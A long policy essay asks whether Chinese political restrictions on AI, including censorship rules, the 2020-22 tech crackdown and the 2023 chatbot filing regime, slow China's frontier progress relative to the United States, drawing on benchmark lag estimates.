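# Do China's Political Restrictions on AI Slow Its Frontier Progress Relative to Liberal Democracies?

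## The question, the restrictions and the size of the gap

China develops more advanced artificial intelligence (AI) than any country except the United States, and its government controls the technology more closely than liberal democracies do. Chinese officials censor what AI models write about politics, decide which chatbots companies may offer to the public, and intervene in the companies' dealings with foreign buyers and chip suppliers. Since at least 2023, Chinese companies have also trailed American ones in building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Whether political control contributes to this gap is disputed.

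The dispute matters because it bears on American policy. A democracy that slows its own AI companies, for instance by requiring more tests before release, loses some of its lead over China. If Beijing's restrictions continually slow Chinese AI, they partly restore that lead, and democracies can be more cautious. If the restrictions have little effect on China's progress, each month of delay shortens a lead that may be only a few months long.

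Worry about that lead predates ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the Biden administration imposed broad export controls (government limits on the sale or use of goods and technology abroad) on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has since published two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies keep their lead, write the rules and have the best chance of engaging China on safety. In the other, the United States leaves loopholes in its chip policy, Chinese firms catch up, and authoritarian governments shape the norms. Anthropic competes with those firms, so its scenarios are advocacy from an interested party, but similar ideas are familiar in Washington, where people also estimate the size of the gap. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes Yusuf Mahmood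 of the America First Policy Institute, who says Chinese frontier AI is "about seven months behind America's".

Chinese models could still do harm if they trailed the frontier by seven months, because a capable non-frontier model can help someone break into a computer network. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, or weights. Users can then strip out the safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. How cautious democracies can be therefore depends on what the trailing models can do as well as on how far they trail.

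### What Beijing restricts

Several Chinese state agencies impose restrictions at different stages of AI work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content and registers public AI services, is the main regulator of content and deployment. It enforces the Interim Measures, China's 2023 regulation on generative AI services offered to the public. The regulation requires companies to keep forbidden political material out of their models' answers and to go through a review before they release a chatbot to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority, polices the companies themselves and had a large part in the crackdown on technology firms that began in 2020.

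Controls on people are less formal. Officials have advised leading AI researchers against some foreign travel. The commerce ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, can also restrict capital by delaying or blocking deals with foreign buyers. Regulators have pressed companies to buy domestic chips instead of chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. This affects access to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which US export controls already make scarce in China.

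A pre-launch review applies to a finished product, so a laboratory can keep training its next model while officials carry it out, whereas a chip shortage limits the training itself. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, made a similar distinction. It judged that China's regulations probably hamper AI capabilities and lengthen development timelines, but only for developers aiming at public-facing products, and that they are unlikely to affect frontier advances.

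### How analysts measure the lag

The lag is the number of months between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in the best Chinese model. Analysts can't measure it directly because no two models have quite the same abilities, so they combine the results of many tests, or benchmarks, into one score. They then take the best Chinese score on a given day and find how long ago the best American score was at that level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best model. Nearly all published figures are for the backward-looking gap.

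The research group Epoch AI maintains one widely used scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils and exam questions on a common scale. Each model has a single hidden ability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability), and Epoch fits all of these together so that they reproduce the observed scores as closely as possible. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses a simpler relative of the method. In its version, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

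p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ the task's difficulty and σ the S-shaped logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance.

Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones from 2023 to about the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and found the last date on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

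Even on an agreed scale, the measured lag depends on which American model is used for comparison, because the frontier moves in steps. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026, a score of 157.3. That falls between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, at 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 5, at 158.6. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the earlier OpenAI model and 4.4 months counting from the later one. scaling01 got the same range from preliminary scores, and 6.1 months from smooth trend lines drawn through each country's best models.

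The choice of scale affects the estimated gap far more than the counting rule does. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Tests of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, which does not weight benchmarks by difficulty. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote after the launch that China had caught up, and that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag. The article that reports his claim, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, cites Artificial Analysis for Kimi K3's rank behind only two American models, but the claim does not hold on ECI.

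### Open against closed is a different comparison

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. The gap between open and closed models therefore resembles the gap between China and the United States, and people often quote one as if it were the other.

Epoch AI measured the open-closed gap from January 1 to May 28, 2026 and found an average of four months. This figure covers the best open model from any country, over a different period and under a more lenient matching rule than the seven-month figure above, so it doesn't show that China has nearly halved its lag. For January 2023 to October 2025, roughly the years of the seven-month figure, Epoch had put open models only three months behind. That gap is shorter than China's partly because the best open model was sometimes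 American in those years, as when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

The same Epoch analysis contains a useful puzzle. Besides the four months, it reports that open models trailed by 8 index points on average. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, and at that pace 8 points are

8 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.57 years,

or about seven months. So the same models are four months behind or seven, depending on the arithmetic. Most of the difference lies in how Epoch matches models to release dates. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recomputes them on many resampled versions of its data, and it counts an open model as having caught an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This gives the open model the benefit of the doubt. When Epoch requires a strictly higher central score, the four months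 become six. A frontier that moves in steps instead of along a line could easily account for the remaining month.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, likewise compares open with closed models, but on a different Artificial Analysis scale built for comparisons over time. The best open model on December 3, 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, which gives Raschka's figure of about three months. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The other 29 days accrued because a measured lag grows by one day every day until the next release. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, records that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on October 23, which would make the lag 52 days. The October date is arguably the right one for comparing countries,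 since the capability existed in China before anyone could download the weights.

### Votes, private tests and unreleased models

The smallest reported gap comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. This figure compares the two countries across both open and closed models. The Next Web (2026) gives the underlying scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. The scores come from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

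Headlines like Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) followed, but the percentage means very little. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only differences count and the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any model. On the usual rating formula, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), the American leader had more than 1,300 points and the Chinese one fewer than 1,000, which means voters would have preferred the American model at least 85% of the time. The gap has therefore narrowed, but it is a gap in how much people like the answers, and many questions people ask chatbots are ones that several models answer well.

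The US government's estimate is at the other end of the range. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested a gap of about two months. The two sets of tests differ most where DeepSeek could not have prepared. On a well-known public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Over the whole suite, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

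CAISI is part of the US government and was measuring a US lead, so its method deserves scrutiny. It committed to its suite of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out set-up errors. Epoch's index also puts DeepSeek V4 just below GPT-5, the eight-month-old model that CAISI judged equal to it. A better objection is that the eight-month estimate is based on one model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek V4, and Epoch scores it nearly two points higher, though the error margins overlap. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June matched an American one from December, a gap of six months.

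*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found a longer lag on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks because they can see the questions. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, public benchmarks understate the lag. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low for this reason.

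The American lead also looks shorter when companies hold models back. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced it on April 7 for a limited programme, and only on June 9 released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates at about the same level. Dating that capability from its public release rather than from February makes the American lead three and a half months shorter. scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview. On the trend of July 2026, they would do so around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. They may match it sooner, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Claude Fable 5 in the autumn of 2026 on the scale Raschka uses, although a result on one index does not settle a forecast made on another.

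Most estimates of the 2026 gap that are given in months and based on broad sets of tests fall between three and eight months. The low end comes from public benchmarks and the most recent models, while the high end comes from private benchmarks and a model that may not have been China's best.

### Delay, drag and cap

A restriction can hold back progress in three ways. A delay is a one-off loss of time, after which progress resumes at its old speed. A drag lowers the speed for as long as the restriction lasts. A cap sets a level that progress cannot pass.

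Suppose the frontier advances 14 points a year, which is Epoch's figure, and a rival starts level with it. A restriction that stops the rival's work for six months leaves it 7 points behind. If the rival then advances at the same rate as the frontier, it remains permanently six months behind. If the restriction instead makes the rival 10% slower, the rival gains 12.6 points a year and falls another 1.4 points behind each year, which is about 1.2 months of frontier progress. A cap stops the rival from improving, so its lag grows by 12 months a year.

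| Years since the restriction began | Lag under a six-month delay | Lag under a 10% drag | Lag under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 1.2 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 2.4 months | 24 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |

The drag matters most for the policy argument. A drag of 10% would let American companies pause for about five weeks every year without reducing their lead, while a delay would allow only one pause.

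A drag of this size is very hard to detect. After two years it amounts to 2.4 months, less than the difference between two credible measurements of the same model. In Epoch's scores, whether China appears slower or faster than the frontier depends on the start date. From DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by 11.9 points a year, about 15% slower than the frontier's trend. Starting 25 days earlier, with DeepSeek-V3, gives a rate of 15.6 points a year, about 11% faster than the trend.

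A cap on Chinese progress is easier to rule out, at least so far, because Chinese models' scores have kept rising.

### Why the lag does not identify its cause

Even if everyone agreed that the gap was six months, that would not show how much Beijing's rules contribute to it, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy. American companies also have far more private money. Caixin Global, summarising the Stanford report, puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's. Recorded Future thinks Chinese government funding, however, probably exceeds that of US federal and state governments. The two countries' aims may also differ. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not pursuing artificial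 general intelligence. A country with that goal might accept being a few months behind the frontier.

The openness of Chinese models also makes it harder to attribute their lag to politics. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert treats the long-run course of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, since revenue pays for the next round of investment. American open models fit his view. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese censorship played no part in Ergo's lag, so anyone who attributes Kimi's three-month lag to Chinese politics needs to explain why an American open model was even further behind.

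Other forces shorten the lag and can hide a real delay caused by political control. A follower knows which ideas worked and can skip the ones that failed. It can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says it has traced such efforts to Chinese laboratories, though nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. If political control set the Chinese industry back a month a year and following closely saved it two, every chart described above would look as if political control had no effect.

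Answering the question directly would require comparing China with a hypothetical China that had the same chips, money and position as follower, but not the restrictions. The nearest substitutes are episodes in which Beijing tightened or relaxed one kind of control at a known date, preferably for only some companies, while chips and budgets stayed roughly the same. Few episodes meet all these conditions. The earliest candidate, the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020, has at least one advantage over the rest because it was under way almost two years before Washington's chip controls of October 2022.

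## The crackdown on Chinese technology companies, 2020 to 2022

Until 2020, Beijing spent heavily on AI and did little to restrain it. In 2017 the government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and provinces and cities competed for AI companies with subsidies and research parks. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI start-up funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, above the American share of 38%. These figures come from *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a July 2025 history from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The science ministry ran AI policy in those years, and the CAC had only a minor role.

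### The campaign

In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, at the last minute. The listing was to raise about $34 billion, more than any before it. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised Beijing's approach to financial regulation, and he withdrew from public view after the listing was halted. In December, the leadership made "preventing the disorderly expansion of capital" one of its eight economic tasks for 2021, according to *A recent regulatory storm in China*.

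Beijing issued antitrust guidelines for online platforms in February 2021. That April it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, about 4% of the company's sales, for forcing merchants to sell only through its sites. In the summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, although regulators had advised it to wait. Within days the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the company. Didi eventually had to pay $1.2 billion in fines and give up the listing, according to The Wire China.

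None of these cases was about AI, but the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, came closer. They cover the software that chooses what people see in news and video feeds. Platforms had to register their algorithms, let users turn off personalised recommendations, and spread "positive energy", a requirement that Carnegie considers too vague to enforce. A second set of rules, in force from January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar synthetic media. It requires labels on AI-generated content and real names from users. The CAC later adapted the registration system for chatbots.

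The government cracked down partly to move money out of consumer internet companies and into semiconductors, new materials and other "hard tech", and it was not aiming to slow AI. Fortune (2021) quotes Jude Blanchette, then a China specialist at a Washington think tank: "Xi doesn't care whether people can have their meals delivered 14% faster."

### How it could have slowed AI anyway

Venture capitalists fund young companies in exchange for shares and profit by selling those shares, usually after the company lists on a stock market or when a bigger company buys it. The crackdown made both kinds of sale harder. After the Didi investigation, companies that listed in New York risked being investigated at home. The big platforms, which had been major investors in start-ups, also pulled back. Tencent cut its stake in the retailer JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and ByteDance, the owner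 of TikTok, closed its strategic investment department a month later. The Japanese research institute RIETI notes that the Japanese investor SoftBank said it would hold off investing in China until the extent of the crackdown became clear.

Founders became cautious too. A Foreign Affairs article, *China's Private Sector Pivot* (2026), describes how penalties arrived faster than companies could interpret the rules, leading entrepreneurs to cut investment or move abroad. Such uncertainty ought to discourage projects like large language models, which cost a great deal long before they earn anything.

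The state also bought stakes in companies. In 2021 an investor affiliated with the CAC took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese business, which gave the agency a seat on the board. Investors call such a stake a "golden share". It is worth little financially but lets officials block decisions. A company with a censor on its board might well avoid an unpredictable product like a chatbot, though outsiders can rarely tell whether a veto, or the fear of one, changed a particular decision.

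### What the studies found

Few studies measure any of this. The most careful is by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, who summarise it in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. They sorted Chinese start-ups into 168 industries and identified 41 in which six large platforms, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, already had a strong presence. They then compared these exposed industries with the other 127, over the year before and the year after the guidelines of February 2021. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed parallel paths if Beijing had done nothing. In simplified form, their equation is

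ln(1 + yᵢₜ) = β(afterₜ × exposedᵢ) + industryᵢ + monthₜ + errorᵢₜ,

where y is the number of investments, or of new companies, in industry *i* and month *t*. The industry and month terms absorb lasting differences between industries and swings that affect all of them. What remains, β, is roughly the proportional change in exposed industries relative to the rest.

Investments fell by 22.66% and new companies by 17.37% relative to the comparison group, mostly because of a drop in early-stage funding. The investment count excludes the six platforms' own investments, so it measures how other investors reacted. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, a 2023 draft by the same researchers with slightly larger estimates, also reports a test that picked 41 industries at random 500 times. The average effect was close to zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the declines.

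The raw averages in that draft are less dramatic. Monthly investments per exposed industry fell from 3.43 to 3.08, a drop too small to distinguish from noise, while in the other industries they rose from 3.84 to 5.18, or 35%. Most of the measured effect is therefore growth that the exposed industries missed. If investors moved money from the exposed industries to the others, the comparison also exaggerates the total loss, because each move lowers one figure and raises the other. Rong and colleagues doubt that investors simply took their money abroad, but investors may still have moved it within China, as Beijing wanted.

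The bigger problem for AI is that the 41 exposed industries include video games, food delivery and online tutoring but no AI industry. The main sample also omits 16 industries that the government's industrial plan favoured. AI companies were therefore either in the comparison group, where investment rose, or outside the sample. The study is good evidence that the crackdown hurt start-ups near the big platforms, but it provides no evidence that AI start-ups lost investment, and some may have gained it.

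Other work is less direct. *Analysing the Impact of China's Crackdown on Stock Market Performance* (2025) reports a significant fall in the share prices of six technology companies, using a variable that marks the period from November 2020. That variable also captures the effects of other events in those years, such as the pandemic, unless the model controls for them. The Diplomat (2024) cites ministry data showing that the number of new technology start-ups fell by more than 20% from 2022 to 2023, but by then the crackdown had largely ended and the economy was in a slump. There is even less evidence on patents or AI research.

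Investment had also been under pressure before the crackdown. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) notes that Chinese AI funding fell significantly in 2019, as investors applied stricter tests to start-ups. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, found that independent venture funds invested less in industries exposed to the US-China trade war, partly because they had become less likely to sell their stakes successfully. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024) found a sizeable fall in venture investment after China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016, during the supposedly permissive years. These earlier shocks probably caused some of the damage that people attribute to the crackdown.

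### Did the crackdown cost China the lead in language models?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese entrepreneurs asked why nobody in China had built it. The New York Times' *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT* (2023) blamed censorship, heavier state intervention, and entrepreneurs' own reluctance to invest for the long term.

The dates don't support the stronger claim that China lost a lead it would otherwise have had. OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, five months before Beijing stopped the Ant listing. The rules on synthetic media took effect only after ChatGPT's release. European and Japanese companies had faced no such crackdown, and none had launched a rival to ChatGPT either.

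A likelier cause is that China had focused on a different kind of AI, computer vision, which is software that interprets images. SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition, and Hikvision led in surveillance. Carnegie says that Chinese leaders thought of AI as a set of separate applications like these, and that policymakers did not yet see the potential of generative models. The state was deploying surveillance systems widely, so political priorities may have shaped Chinese AI more through government purchases than through fines.

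The weaker claim that the crackdown left Chinese companies slower to respond is more plausible. China's longest measured lag was behind GPT-4, as one would expect if investors and founders had spent two years being careful. But OpenAI's head start would also produce a long lag, and so might the American chip controls of October 2022, although Carnegie thinks their early effect was modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips. The lag behind later models has mostly been shorter, so if the crackdown did slow Chinese companies, the effect seems to have been temporary.

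The crackdown may even have helped by pushing companies toward AI. After Beijing limited Ant's expansion in finance, Alibaba concentrated on cloud computing and AI and built the Qwen family of open models. Ant's research spending more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, and much of it now goes to language models. The Foreign Affairs article attributes this shift to political pressure, but big technology companies everywhere turned to AI after ChatGPT, and Alibaba would probably have done so without a fine.

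### Beijing's cycle of control

According to Carnegie, Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is sound, and loosens control when it feels behind and needs growth.

| Period | Beijing's view of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Subsidies, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in key areas | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown, algorithm rules |
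| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules for chatbots |
| Since early 2025 | Competitive, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak economy | Mixed |

If Carnegie is right, Beijing relaxes political restrictions once they leave China visibly behind, as it did in 2023 when it softened its draft rules for public chatbots within three months. Restrictions may therefore ease just when they begin to hold back Chinese AI, which would give them less time to add to China's lag. They would help the United States most when its lead was small, and least when China had fallen far behind and was determined to catch up.

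The thesis also complicates a popular argument that regulation is harmless. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that China has largely caught up over four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. This is good evidence that heavy regulation and rapid progress can coexist. But if success leads Beijing to regulate, rules and progress will tend to increase together even when the rules do some harm.

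Some effects of the crackdown persisted after the government relaxed its rules. American investors had funded Chinese start-ups for two decades, but by July 2024 they were leaving, Jiang and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. The Foreign Affairs article found that confidence among entrepreneurs was still low in 2026, years after the campaign had ended.

The economic half of the thesis fits the record poorly. Growth was strong in the permissive years, and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth was even lower than in 2022. Technological confidence fits better, but there are only four periods to compare, and Carnegie drew their boundaries knowing what Beijing had done. Another, more ordinary explanation is that regulators neglect a fast-growing industry until a crisis gets the leadership's attention, and then every agency acts at once.

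Events since 2025 are a harder test of Carnegie's account because its two conditions no longer rise and fall together. DeepSeek's success restored Beijing's confidence, but venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half year on year in the first quarter of 2025. In January 2026, Guo and Xu still described an economy with weak demand and persistent deflation. Carnegie saw early signs of tightening but made no firm prediction, so its account is compatible with almost any outcome.

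Beijing has since both supported private companies and tightened its control over the technology sector. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma to a meeting with entrepreneurs, and later that year Beijing passed a law promising private companies equal treatment. Regulators have also required labels on AI-generated content, restricted travel by AI researchers and cancelled the sale of the start-up Manus to Meta. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw AI companion features before new rules on human-like chatbots took effect, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Public enforcement against large companies is also rising again, although an economist interviewed in Chen's *'Not a crackdown'* (2026) rejects the comparison with 2021.

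The newest restrictions don't seem to come from confidence. Sheehan thinks the United States regained some of its advantage in the year to June 2026, citing Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign. On Carnegie's account, Beijing should then have loosened its grip. Instead, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that concern about Mythos was among the reasons. The cycle may describe censorship and antitrust better than export controls, which a government can want most when it feels vulnerable.

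## China's 2023 rules for public chatbots

Beijing drafted strict rules for chatbots in the spring of 2023 and had weakened them by the summer, while Chinese companies were hurrying to compete with ChatGPT. The CAC published its draft on April 11. On July 10 it issued the final Interim Measures jointly with six other agencies, including the science ministry and the economic planning agency, and they took effect on August 15. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the final text in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The two texts cover nearly the same topics, so comparing them shows which demands the government dropped.

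| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data are accurate and objective | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it promptly, correct it by means such as retraining, and report it |
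| Research | Covers research and development of generative AI products | Exempts work that does not serve the public |
| Official review | All public services, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, with no mention of timing |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, but officials can suspend the service |

Read literally, the April clause would have prohibited every chatbot, because it required their output to be true. Language models build answers from statistical patterns and sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which developers call hallucination, and nobody in 2023 knew how to prevent it. The July clause requires companies only to make an effort to keep output truthful.

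The three-month deadline would have been expensive to meet, but not impossible. *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an issue paper from the Asia Society, an American policy organisation, explains that companies would have had to adjust their models outside the normal development cycle while still supporting old ones. Retraining also can't guarantee that a model never repeats a forbidden answer, because users can phrase the same request in endless ways. The final text lets companies choose their remedy but adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

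The Chinese government conceded almost nothing on political content. The July list of forbidden content still includes subversion and separatism, and it adds a ban on content that harms the nation's image.

### Why the research exemption matters

In DigiChina's translation, the April draft applied to "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence is less clear and can also mean that the rules apply to anyone who develops or uses such products to serve the public, which would exclude pure research. On that reading, the July exemption only stated what the draft had implied, and Asia Society calls it a clarification. The exemption was still useful, because a laboratory would be unlikely to risk its training budget on one reading of an ambiguous clause.

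The exemption covers companies, universities and other bodies that develop and use generative AI but have not offered it to the mainland public. Under the July text, a frontier laboratory can train a model, test it and have its own engineers write code with it without any approval. Laboratories run many smaller experiments before training a large model, and almost none of the resulting models reach a customer. If the duties in the April draft had applied to all of them, a laboratory might have needed clearance for each promising experiment. Services offered only outside mainland China are also exempt, because the Measures cover services to the public in mainland China.

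The exemption is somewhat weaker than it looks because the Measures also regulate the training data of any company that serves the public, and a company can't clean the data after training the model. It could train one model freely for research and a second, compliant one for release, but large training runs cost so much that few companies would pay for both. A laboratory that plans to release its best model in China therefore has to consider censorship when it chooses its data, long before any official sees the product.

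The Measures also don't distinguish between companies that publish a model's weights and companies that run a service. Asia Society pointed out that the developer of an open model can hardly see how others use it, and that hobbyists and students would lack the resources to meet all the duties.

### What a company must do before launch

The Measures call the approval procedure a "filing", but in practice it works like a licence because officials test the product and can reject it. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide to algorithm and model filing describes the steps.

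A company first notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives the filing form. It then assesses its own model and submits the results with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked-keyword list and test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with moderation filters on and some with them off. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the paperwork or the model and applies again. If it passes, the file goes to the CAC in Beijing, which repeats both checks and either issues a filing number or makes the company start again. The guide sets no deadline for either office.

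The account without filters lets officials see how the model itself behaves. A company can easily censor a chatbot by placing a second program in front of it that blocks certain words. That may resolve users' complaints, but it can't help the model pass a test with the filter off, so companies have to train the model to be politically cautious.

A company that builds an application on someone else's approved model registers with the local CAC office and doesn't need to submit a safety assessment report.

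For the assessment, companies follow TC260-003, a technical standard that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released in February 2024. The standard, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 range from copyright infringement to unreliable medical information.

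The company compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. It also writes at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It updates these questions monthly. Then it takes samples and scores them.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of illegal or unhealthy content |
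| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of such content |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Before any of this, a company has to discard every data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

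The 90% pass mark is lenient for a censorship rule. A model can give forbidden answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, all written by the company itself, and still pass. A sensible company will aim a little higher because the test uses a sample. A model whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass only about half the time, while one at 91.5% would pass about 95% of the time. Officials then run their own tests and may well ask harder questions.

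The limit on refusals is more awkward for companies, because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, its history and its revolutionary martyrs. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

### What changed in the standard

The government has revised the standard once. The new version, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and was still the finalised version when CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) appeared in May 2026. The pass marks and the sizes of the keyword list and question banks are the same as in 2024. Those sizes had also not changed since the draft of October 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

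These numbers carry less legal weight than their precision suggests, because the letter T in the code marks a recommended standard. The bank sizes were already recommendations in 2024, and a company that missed them could still report that it fully met the requirements. In 2025 the government moved the bank sizes and refusal rates to an appendix "for reference", but kept the 90% rate in the main text as a requirement. Companies still have good reason to meet all the numbers, because the new standard's introduction describes it as support for the filing procedure.

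The revision also removed two requirements from the main text. One required companies that build on another firm's model to use only models already filed with the authorities. The other banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Taken literally, this ban would have excluded Wikipedia, one of the most useful sources for training a language model. The 2025 text still allows foreign data in a "reasonable" combination with domestic data, and it adds checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on phones.

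DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and the start-up MiniMax helped draft the 2025 version. Rules that leading developers helped write are unlikely to stop them from training good models, though the rules may suit large companies better than small ones. CSET also questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter clauses, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

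### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

Some of the best-known warnings predate the July text. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs, that Chinese language models trailed American ones and depended on American research, and that censorship was a further handicap. They concluded that Washington could regulate its own companies without handing China the lead. Toner had helped translate the April draft for DigiChina, so the three knew the rules well, but they were judging a version that Beijing was about to soften. The economist Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, argued more broadly that a state which controls information so tightly will handicap a technology that depends on it.

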